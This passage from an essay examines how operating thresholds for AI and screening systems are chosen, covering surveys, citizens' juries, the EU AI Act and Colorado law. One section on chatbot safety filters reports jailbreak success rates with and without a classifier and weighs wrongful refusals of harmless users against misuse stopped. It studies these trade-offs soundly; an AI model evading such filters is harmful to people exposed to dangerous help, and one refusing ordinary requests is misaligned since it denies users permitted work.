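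Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked patients and professionals such as radiologists, surgeons and nurses the same questions. Participants chose between a standard bowel scan and an enhanced one that would find one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened. The researchers varied the enhanced scan's specificity across ten questions to find the point at which each person would go back to the standard scan. They asked about polyps separately. The table shows the median answers of 72 patients and 50 professionals.

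| | Drop in specificity accepted | False positives accepted per extra case |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, cancer | 85 points | 4,250 |
| Professionals, cancer | 25 points | 1,250 |
| Patients, polyps | 55 points | 22 |
| Professionals, polyps | 15 points | 6 |

(The published polyp ratios are about a third too high, because they count people who have polyps as possible false positives.)

By either group's standard, England should lower its bowel screening threshold to 20 as soon as it has the staff, since even the last step from 40 to 20 requires only 93 follow-ups per extra cancer found. But some patients probably had not thought their answers through. A false positive on the scan leads to a colonoscopy, and the researchers told participants that one colonoscopy in 500 tears the bowel. Someone who accepts 4,250 of these colonoscopies to find one cancer is therefore also accepting eight or nine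 torn bowels. When the researchers explained the harms to people who had accepted the worst scan offered, about a third changed their minds.

Participants may also have thought in percentage points. Patients gave up 85 points of specificity for cancer and 55 for polyps, but cancer was 125 times rarer, so the resulting ratios differ almost 200-fold. Anyone who trades percentages this way ends up with an enormous cost ratio for a rare disease, as a developer does with Youden's index.

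Other surveys give much lower numbers. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 people in the UK to choose repeatedly between two screening programmes and no screening. For each programme, the survey listed the cancers, deaths, overdiagnoses, false positives and false negatives per 1,000 people over a lifetime of screening. The weights the researchers inferred imply that people would accept roughly 140 more false positives to avoid one death, and roughly ten to avoid one false negative. The second figure excludes most of the harm of a missed cancer, because the survey listed deaths separately. Still, 140 is well below what most of the US women accepted, perhaps because people could see all the consequences side by side.

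The averages don't show how sharply participants differed. About two thirds preferred screening almost regardless of the numbers, even when it did harm and prevented no cancers or deaths. About a quarter weighed the benefits against the harms. Most participants found the task difficult, and the researchers did not check whether they had understood it. A programme can't sensibly base its threshold on a preference for screening that only does harm, but the answers from people who made trade-offs could help inform it.

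How researchers ask the question affects the answer. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a European survey in which over 60% of women accepted a 20% false positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, or about seven false positives per cancer. That doesn't show that they would have refused 70 false positives per cancer. Professionals are affected as well as patients, and the clinicians whom Van Calster and colleagues consulted about ovarian tumours also disagreed widely. It would be sensible to ask the question in several ways and rule out thresholds that hardly anyone accepts in any version.

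### Choosing for oneself

If people disagree this much, one solution is to let each person choose their own threshold. A doctor would need a calibrated model and a way to find the patient's threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes counting up from a risk of 2%, where a biopsy is plainly unnecessary, and down from 98%, where it is plainly needed, until the doctor is no longer sure. A doctor could do the same with a patient, and the risk at which the patient becomes unsure is the patient's threshold.

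*A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* instead has the decision maker rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret failing to give necessary treatment and how much they would regret giving unnecessary treatment. Ratings of 80 and 20, for example, give a ratio of 4 and a threshold of 20%. The paper illustrates the method with two imaginary doctors, so it doesn't show how well patients would cope with making these ratings.

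People may find it easier to choose a threshold after seeing what each one does. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* tests a model that uses scans and a blood marker to predict significant prostate cancer. In about 260 men, a threshold of 25% avoided 44 biopsies compared with an existing rule and missed no additional cancers. A threshold of 30% avoided 65 biopsies but missed six more cancers. Of the 21 extra biopsies avoided at 30%, 15 were needless, so the higher threshold avoided 2.5 needless biopsies for each additional cancer it missed. A man who would accept three needless biopsies to find one cancer should therefore choose 25%. The paper suggests that a higher threshold may suit someone who is very keen to avoid a biopsy or has a limited life expectancy.

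People with diabetes already set their own alert thresholds. A continuous glucose monitor measures sugar levels through a sensor under the skin and sounds an alert when they get too low or too high. The monitor doesn't need AI, but setting its thresholds involves the same choice as setting an AI system's error tolerance. *Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes systems that let users choose different alert levels for different times of day. On the Medtronic and Dexcom systems, users can turn off every alert except the urgent one at 55 mg/dL, which is dangerously low.

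*Accuracy and Safety of Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Adults* reports how accurate the glucose alerts were at several levels. For 308 people with a sensor on the arm, an alert level of 70 produced 7,339 alerts, 87% of them correct, and the sensor detected 89% of the lows. A level of 90 produced 16,749 alerts, 92% of them correct. Someone who chooses 90 gets more warning but more than twice as many interruptions, many when no treatment is needed. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* calls this a choice between risk and nuisance, and recommends adjusting the levels for exercise or illness.

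Letting users set their own glucose alerts has had mixed results, since alarm fatigue is one of the most common reasons people give for abandoning their monitors. But a user who picks a bad alert level finds out within days and can change it, whereas a man who picks a bad biopsy threshold may find out years later, when it is too late to do much about it. The compulsory alert at 55 mg/dL also seems a reasonable limit, because a person with very low blood sugar may be asleep or too confused to notice.

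Many people won't want to choose any threshold they like. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight professionals used an AI system that marks brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Only three thought its threshold was right, yet six opposed a slider for adjusting it. The paper suggests offering two or three vetted settings instead. If trained staff don't want a slider, patients probably need a good default as well.

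### Citizens' juries

A public programme may need one threshold for everyone. The people running it could ask a citizens' jury, a small group chosen to reflect the population, to recommend one. *Evaluating the use of citizens' juries in food policy* describes the usual process. The organisers recruit 12 to 24 people, experts brief them and answer questions, and facilitators help them deliberate. The jurors then make recommendations that policymakers can consider.

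Taylor, Dennison and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of risk stratification within bowel cancer screening*, asked two juries, with 16 members in total, whether the blood threshold in English screening should vary with a person's age, sex and test results. The jurors considered this over two days in 2022 and agreed unanimously that it could. The researchers didn't ask them to choose a number, so the juries didn't decide what the error rates should be.

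Jurors were uneasy about rationing. One felt that two people with the same blood count "deserve the same place in the queue". Others worried that people with blood in their sample would be refused a colonoscopy because they were otherwise at low risk. The researchers describe this as an area of confusion, but the jurors had a point, because any threshold above zero excludes some people with blood in their sample. If the threshold also varies with risk, some people are refused a colonoscopy with a reading that would have qualified someone else.

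Time to deliberate may reduce the enthusiasm for screening that surveys find. In *Involving a Citizens' Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer* (Mosconi, Colombo and colleagues, 2016), 15 Italians read an information booklet and attended a two-day meeting with experts. Twelve decided that the health service should discourage a common blood test for prostate cancer in men aged 55 to 69. Most public health agencies already advised against recommending the test to men without symptoms, so the jurors may simply have adopted the experts' view, though a jury is only useful if evidence can change its members' minds.

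A jury could also choose a numerical threshold. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues ran two five-day juries in the UK, each with 18 members, who voted on three AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions. The scenarios were stroke diagnosis, kidney matching, job applications and minor offences, according to the Jefferson Center, a US organisation that promotes such juries. A programme could ask a jury to vote on three thresholds in the same way, after showing it how many people each threshold would wrongly flag and how many it would miss.

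Critics can fairly object that 16 or 18 people don't represent a country. The organisers of an Irish jury described by Participedia drew 24 members at random from 371 applicants and matched them to census data. The matching balances age and education, but people who apply to spend a weekend on policy are still unusual. Pop Stefanija and Heyman add that a jury's setup affects who can speak and what jurors can know. A large survey is more representative but gives people minutes to think instead of days. An authority could use both and, if their results differed widely, find out what the jurors had learned.

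A bigger problem is that a jury may have little influence. The Irish jury voted on 25 recommendations, which went into a report and an open letter to ministers, who can ignore them. An authority that wants more than consultation could promise in advance to adopt the jury's threshold or publish its reasons for choosing another. It could also give patients seats on the body that recommends the threshold, as the UK National Screening Committee did for bowel screening.

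### Inferring a ratio from comparisons

People who can't say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm may still be able to choose between two sets of results. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) proposed using such choices to infer how much weight people give each kind of error. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues reported what they believe was the first trial with real users in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022).

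They trained a simple model to diagnose breast cancer from 699 past cases, half of which they kept for testing. Ten participants then saw pairs of diagrams showing how many patients out of 100 the model would diagnose correctly, miss or wrongly flag at two thresholds, and chose the one they preferred. The software began with thresholds of 0, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. After four comparisons between neighbouring thresholds, it kept the half of the range that contained the participant's favourite, repeating this until the range was narrower than five percentage points. The midpoint of that range is the participant's threshold, which determines the cost ratio.

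| Inferred threshold | Cost ratio | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 31 | 2 |
| 12.5% | 7 | 3 |
| 14.1% | 6 | 3 |
| 32.8% | 2 | 1 |
| 35.9% | 1.8 | 1 |

The researchers then gave each participant 15 more random pairs. The inferred ratio predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's choices, and at least 87% for nine of the ten. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not compare it with a simpler method, and a rule such as "choose whichever misses fewer cancers" might have done nearly as well.

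The interviews afterwards give a better reason to take the method seriously. All ten participants considered a missed cancer worse than a false positive, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found the comparisons easier. They also wanted to know more about what each error would do to a patient, which the software hadn't told them.

The participants were all graduates aged 25 to 28, and nobody used their thresholds to treat patients. Their ratios are far below the 4,250 that Boone's patients accepted. Part of the gap may come from age, but much of it probably comes from the display, because a diagram of 100 patients can't show thousands of false positives. Comparisons may make a ratio easier to express, but whoever designs the display still influences the ratio people choose.

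### When the errors fall on different people

All these methods work best in screening, where the same person faces both risks before the test. Loan applicants mainly face the risk of being wrongly refused, so nearly all would choose approval. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, approving everyone would cut the lender's profit from $90,000 to $18,000, and riskier people who had not applied before would soon do so. But if the lender recovers its losses through higher interest, borrowers as a group share those losses. A panel of borrowers could then reasonably choose between a stricter cutoff with cheaper loans and a more lenient one with more expensive loans.

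The general public may accept an error rate that still leaves officials with many people to check. Wernick, Medlar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, surveyed 1,550 Finns about software that flags passengers as possible criminals or terrorists. Each respondent read a scenario in which the software had wrongly flagged between one and 30 of 200 passengers, and chose whether to put security or privacy first. From the answers, they estimated that people would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 passengers for air travel and about 22 for sea travel. At the rate for air travel, officials in the EU would have to check around 140,000 air passengers a day by hand.

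Respondents accepted about as many false alarms whether the software had found four real threats or none. The number of real threats should have mattered to people weighing security against privacy. Finns' unusually high trust in their police may partly explain the result, but Wernick and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have thought of false alarms as something that happens to other people.

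That may well be true for most of them, since only about 2% said they belonged to an ethnic group that suffers discrimination in Finland. If police facial recognition used a threshold chosen by majority vote, people the software rarely mistakes for someone else would outvote people it often misidentifies, such as the black women in the National Physical Laboratory's test. A jury on facial recognition should therefore see the error rates for each group and include enough people from the groups most at risk that their views are heard. Crime victims should have a say too, because people worried only about being stopped would want the threshold as high as possible.

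Even in screening, one person's choice can affect others if they share a clinic. In the programme with 10,000 participants and 300 follow-up appointments, the higher threshold (B) flags 268 people if everyone uses it, which leaves appointments to spare. If one participant in ten chooses the lower threshold (A), the total rises to about 349, so 49 people have to wait. The extra people flagged have a 2.5% chance of having the disease, compared with 26% for those flagged at B. If appointments are first come, first served, some of the higher-risk people will wait behind lower-risk ones.

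The clinic could see people with the highest scores first. Participants could still choose the lower threshold, but they might wait longer for their appointment. Glucose monitors don't have this problem, which is another reason individual choice suits them.

### Being told, opting out and appealing

Organisations often offer affected people something weaker than a choice of threshold, the weakest being information. In the Norwegian breast screening programme, women considered it important to know whether AI helps to read their images, according to AuntMinnie's *Women with AI knowledge more willing to be in AI imaging studies*. People need to know the threshold before they can object to it, though information about harms may not change what they do. In the Italian trial reported in *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice*, 38% of women who used an online decision aid knew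 about overdiagnosis, compared with 25% of those who got a standard brochure. In both groups, more than 90% had a positive attitude to screening and intended to take part.

Opting out gives people some control, but only over whether the system judges them. *Societal views on using risk-based innovations to inform cancer screening* (Dennison, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes three UK juries on new ways of estimating cancer risk, including AI analysis of medical records. All three found the idea generally acceptable and insisted that opting out must be straightforward. But if a screening programme offers only one threshold, a woman who wants fewer false alarms must either accept it or leave and give up the chance of early diagnosis. Some women who stop attending after a false positive may be making this choice. A person walking past a police camera often can't opt out at all, and someone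 who refuses a credit check may not get the loan.

An appeal, such as a challenge to a decision based on a credit score, comes after the system has acted. It can correct wrong data or add facts that the score left out, but it usually doesn't change the threshold. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with more than a 10% chance of default, and an applicant with a 12% chance appeals. If the data are correct, the appeal will probably fail, although 88% of such applicants would repay.

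Appeals also come almost entirely from people affected by false positives. A refused borrower or a wrongly stopped passer-by knows that something has happened, but a patient whose cancer the system missed receives a reassuring letter and has no reason to complain. An organisation that adjusted its threshold in response to appeals would therefore hear very little about misses.

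## What AI rules say about thresholds and what they could require

Appeals and opt-outs usually leave the threshold unchanged, so people who object to it need rules that bind whoever sets it. The EU's AI Act, an ambitious attempt at such rules, covers "high-risk" systems, including AI that assesses creditworthiness, most police facial recognition and AI in many medical devices. The Act affects who sets an operating threshold and what they have to write down, but it doesn't set one for any of these systems.

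### What the AI Act leaves to the provider

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider (the developer who puts the system on the market) to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes that judgment, but in practice the provider makes it first, and an outside body checks the provider's work only for some products. A company that sells cancer-detection software therefore decides how many missed cancers are acceptable. The Act's preamble suggests involving outside stakeholders "when relevant", but Article 9 doesn't require the company to consult patients.

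Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". These thresholds are most naturally read as pass marks for the test rather than operating thresholds. For example, the IDx-DR trial had to show that the system's sensitivity was above 75%. Fixing the pass mark in advance stops a provider from choosing it after seeing the results, but the provider still decides what it is.

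Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying which measure to use or what level is enough. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, the measures used and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. A provider could probably comply by reporting one sensitivity and one specificity at the default threshold. A hospital could not work out from those two numbers how well the system would perform at a lower threshold.

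Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them, which includes being able to disregard or reverse an output. This helps mainly with false positives, because a nurse can dismiss a false alarm but can't respond to an alert that never appeared. This oversight also works one case at a time, and the people doing it have no duty to ask whether the threshold is right.

Article 26 contains the deployer's main duties. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and tell the provider about risks it discovers. If the instructions specify a threshold, a deployer that uses a different one is not following them.

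### Can moving the threshold turn a hospital into a provider?

Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's testing and paperwork. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it in the first conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

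If the provider assessed a range of thresholds, a hospital can move the threshold within that range without becoming a provider. The case is harder if the provider assessed only one. Suppose a hospital moves the system in the earlier screening example from threshold B to threshold A. Sensitivity rises from 70% to 90% and specificity falls from 98% to 90%. The accuracy stated in the instructions is now wrong, and the provider never judged the risk at the new error rates to be acceptable. That looks like a substantial modification. A lawyer for the hospital could reply that the model and its purpose are the same and that a threshold is only a setting. This argument seems weaker to me for a large change than for a small one, but the Act doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as a substantial modification.

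The uncertainty could discourage hospitals from fixing a bad threshold. In Grampian, the preset threshold would have recalled nearly half of all women. An EU hospital in the same position would be following its instructions if it kept that threshold, but might become a provider if it chose a better one itself. It would probably ask the vendor to make the change, as Grampian did, and would then depend on the vendor's judgment of which threshold is better. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which would be a good place to settle the matter.

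### Later dates and missing standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

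A provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so providers had no official standard defining an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The extra time could also help people who think it demands too little about thresholds, because the drafters of the accuracy standard could still require error rates at several thresholds without any change to the Act.

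One of the 2026 amendments should help deployers more directly. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the amendment extends this permission to deployers. A bank or police force can therefore check whether its own threshold produces more errors for one group, which the provider's tests at another threshold might not reveal.

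### Colorado's narrower law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI, but repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about matters such as loans, jobs, housing, insurance and health care. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new law drops the old one's requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, as well as its duty of reasonable care. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a pending legal challenge by xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

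In Colorado, developers must give deployers instructions and a description of the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. The list doesn't include error rates. A developer must also notify deployers if it changes the default settings in a way likely to materially affect the tool's performance, which would seem to cover a new default threshold. A deployer that changes the threshold itself probably doesn't become a developer, because Colorado's definition of a substantial modification concerns changes to how people use the tool. Deployers are therefore freer to change the threshold in Colorado than in the EU, whether they make it better or worse.

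Applicants in Colorado may learn more about cutoffs under draft state rules than they do under federal law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require a deployer that turns someone down to disclose any score behind the decision and any factor that led to automatic denial. In one example, an organisation tells a housing grant applicant that their income is above the $75,000 limit, so the applicant learns the cutoff. In another, the notice lists the applicant's credit score of 580 as an automatic denial factor but doesn't give the cutoff.

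The draft makes an exception for lenders that already send the notice federal credit law requires. They would have to add information about the tool and the applicant's rights, but not the automatic-denial factor. Loan applicants could therefore learn less about a cutoff than applicants for a housing grant, even though a cutoff often decides whether they get the loan.

Under the department's revised draft from October, a tool's output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if a decision-maker reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. A deployer can rebut this by showing, for example, that it consistently applied a hard cutoff. Crenshaw (2026) responded for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw wants to go further and exclude tools that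 apply cutoffs set by people, because such tools "exercise no discretion of their own".

Crenshaw has a point when the cutoff applies to a plain fact. If a college rejects everyone with grades below a published minimum, an AI ranking of those applicants makes no difference. But when the cutoff applies to the AI's score, making it strict gives the score more influence. The EU Court reasoned this way about SCHUFA, and Colorado's final rules should make the distinction explicit.

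### Safety filters on general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, set thresholds too. Many run a safety filter that scores requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. A false negative is a dangerous request that gets an answer, and a false positive is a harmless user who gets a refusal.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported both error rates for one such filter. Of 10,000 machine-written attempts to trick its Claude model into giving dangerous help, 86% succeeded without the filter and 4.4% succeeded with it. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

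Whether that is a good trade depends on how common misuse is and how much harm it would do. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt. In a million conversations, the filter would stop about eight attempts that would otherwise have succeeded and refuse about 3,800 harmless users, or roughly 470 for each attempt stopped. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attempt, it would refuse about five harmless users for each attempt stopped. Most people would probably accept 470 refusals to stop someone from building a biological weapon, but not to stop someone from writing a rude poem.

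The EU leaves this judgement largely to the developer. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and points developers to a voluntary code of practice. Developers who follow the code's safety chapter, which is for the most capable models, write their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable and justify them to the EU's AI Office. The chapter lists filters among the possible safeguards but sets no limit on how much misuse they may miss or how many users they may wrongly refuse. Because the chapter is about large-scale risks, it gives developers much more reason to count missed misuse than wrongful refusals.

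Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The amending regulation's preamble mentions content filters and says that safeguards should match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. It doesn't give an error rate, so here too a provider has to decide what is sufficient, and the regulator may disagree.

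### Publishing error rates at several thresholds

Lawmakers could require much more than this. The simplest of six possible requirements is to make developers publish error rates at several thresholds instead of one, as the National Physical Laboratory did for police facial recognition and Whyte and Sun did for bowel screening. Publishing these rates should cost very little, because a developer that has tested a system already has a score for every person in the test and can calculate the error rates at another threshold from those scores. It would need to test more people only where the estimates were too uncertain to be useful.

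The table's figures may not hold at every site. Hospitals needed very different thresholds to get the same sensitivity from Epic's sepsis model, which is a good reason not to copy a threshold from the table. The US health IT office is also dropping its disclosure rules, partly because nobody had shown that they were useful. But the table would give each site something to compare its own results with. If a vendor's table showed that 10% of women should be flagged at the preset threshold, a programme that flagged 48% would know on the first day that something was wrong.

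Companies may also worry about secrecy. Crenshaw argues that disclosing individual scores could help people reverse-engineer a model. Error rates for a whole test population reveal far less. Competitors would mostly learn how good the product is, which customers should know anyway.

### Performance floors

A regulator could require a minimum sensitivity, a minimum specificity or both. The FDA came close to this with the IDx-DR trial, which had to show that sensitivity and specificity were above set values. The UK's 9% limit on recalls in breast screening in effect sets a minimum specificity. Such minimums rule out thresholds that hardly anyone would defend, but someone still has to choose among the rest.

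Floors are most useful when they apply to each group separately. Suppose police facial recognition had to avoid a false match in at least 95% of searches for people who aren't in the database. In the laboratory's test of the Cognitec software, a threshold of 0.80 passes overall, at 97.3%, but fails for black women (90.1%) and Asian men (94.7%). At 0.85, every group passes. The police would find the right person in 16 fewer of every 1,000 searches for someone who is in the database, which seems acceptable.

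The main drawback is the amount of testing required. As with IDx-DR, the closer the required minimum is to a system's expected sensitivity, the more people a trial needs. Testing each group separately multiplies that number, and small companies may struggle to recruit enough people.

A high floor can also keep out a system that is better than nothing. If the FDA had required IDx-DR's trial to rule out a sensitivity of 85% or lower, the system would have failed, and many of its patients would have continued to go without eye examinations. Regulators can reduce this risk by basing the floor on the care people get now and raising it as products improve. The floor also has to be binding, unlike AEYE Health's specificity goal.

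### Adjustment within a tested range

A provider could test a range of thresholds and let deployers choose within it. Avenda's prostate software lets the doctor choose the threshold, and in Grampian's second study the vendor supplied several presets. In the United States, a company could include such a range in a change control plan. In the EU, it could include the range in its first conformity assessment, which should remove the risk that a hospital becomes a provider by choosing a threshold from the range.

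The permitted range should be set in error rates, not scores. In Grampian, the vendor's recalculated threshold was 0.27 before a software upgrade on the X-ray machines and 0.43 after it, so a permitted range of 0.2 to 0.3 would have excluded the new threshold. A permitted recall rate of, say, 6% to 9% would still have worked after the upgrade, as long as someone also checked that the AI was still finding cancers.

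Providers would have to analyse more data, and deployers would need someone who understood the options. A more serious worry is that deployers will choose whatever suits them. UK police forces pushed for a lower match threshold because they wanted more leads, and a short-staffed hospital might choose a higher alert threshold mainly to have fewer alerts to handle. But locking the threshold only gives the choice to the vendor, which has its own interests and knows less about local conditions. A regulator can deal with self-serving choices by allowing a narrower range of thresholds where the deployer doesn't bear the consequences of errors. A hospital could reasonably get a wider range than a police force.

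### Naming the person and recording the ratio

Rules could require an organisation to name whoever approved the threshold and record how many false positives they were willing to accept to avoid one miss. The UK National Screening Committee's minutes show who recommended a bowel screening threshold of 20, and the study of donated kidneys states the ratio behind its main results. Annex IV of the AI Act contains a weaker requirement that providers document their main design choices, any trade-offs and why their performance measures are appropriate, but this file is for the authorities and isn't public.

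Writing this ratio down might take a page and one meeting. The main difficulty is awkwardness, because lawyers will point out that a written ratio could be read aloud in court. "You decided that one missed cancer was worth 40 colonoscopies" would sound terrible to a grieving family, and staff who feared that sentence might invent a vague formula or record nothing useful.

But anyone with error rates at two neighbouring thresholds can work out the ratio even if it was left out. Lowering England's bowel screening threshold from 120 to 80 leads to about 42 follow-ups that find no cancer for each extra cancer found, so whoever approved the change accepted roughly that ratio, whether or not they wrote it down. Legislators could also specify that recording a ratio is not in itself evidence of negligence. That would protect an organisation that thought about the trade-off while leaving it answerable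 for an unreasonable choice.

The record should also show when limited capacity determined the threshold. For England, it might show that the committee favours a threshold of 20 but the NHS has only enough colonoscopists for 80. Readers would then know to argue about staffing rather than the harm of a colonoscopy.

### Rechecking after a change

Error rates can shift when a hospital replaces its machines or its mix of patients changes. The US banking agencies recommend that banks compare predictions with outcomes and consider recalibrating. The AI Act requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life and requires the deployer to monitor it. But neither the agencies' guidance nor the Act sets a firm trigger for rechecking the threshold, such as a requirement to do so within a month of any upgrade to the X-ray machines.

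Rechecking sensitivity is so slow that the machines may be upgraded again before it is finished. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a programme needs roughly 140 women with cancer. If screening finds eight cancers per 1,000 women, that takes more than 17,000 screens, or about a year's work in Grampian.

A programme can check its flag rate, the share of people flagged, much sooner. With 1,000 screens, it can estimate a rate of 10% to within about two percentage points, which would easily have been enough to catch the jump in Grampian after the software upgrades. A sensible rule would require a quick check of the flag rate after every change, with an alarm for sudden falls as well as rises. It would also require a slower check of missed cases, using pooled data from every site with the same equipment. Hospitals would also need their suppliers to tell them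 about software updates in advance, which may be the hardest part to organise.

If a change makes the AI flag the same number of women but the wrong ones, the flag rate won't reveal the problem before the missed cancers appear.

### A way to challenge the threshold itself

Existing rights mostly concern one person's case. The AI Act will let people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask the deployer to explain the AI's role, and Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest some automated decisions. Colorado's law provides for human review where it is "commercially reasonable", but it doesn't require deployers to correct scores, and people can't sue under it. California's rules, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, require businesses to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions (Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view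 from DC*).

People have challenged thresholds or similar choices in other ways. The bowel screening consultation let anyone object to the options. Ed Bridges's case forced South Wales Police to look into bias. US borrowers could once argue that a less discriminatory cutoff was available. The UK government's planned facial recognition watchdog could give people another way to challenge match thresholds, if it has power over them.

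A challenge to the threshold needn't take much time, because one review can serve everybody. The German parliamentary committee's estimate for individual challenges to credit scores comes to 5,000 hours a year. A panel could spend 500 hours reviewing a single cutoff, a tenth of that time.

Making the challenges fair is harder, because people whom the system missed rarely complain. If the panel heard only from people the system flagged, it would keep pushing thresholds in one direction. Patient groups, consumer organisations and victims' groups should therefore be able to bring a challenge without finding an individual who was harmed, and the panel should have to consider both kinds of error whoever complains. It could then judge whether the recorded reasons support the threshold, not just whether the complainant would prefer another one. This would be difficult without published error rates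 and a recorded ratio, because the organisation could defend almost any threshold by calling it a technical matter.
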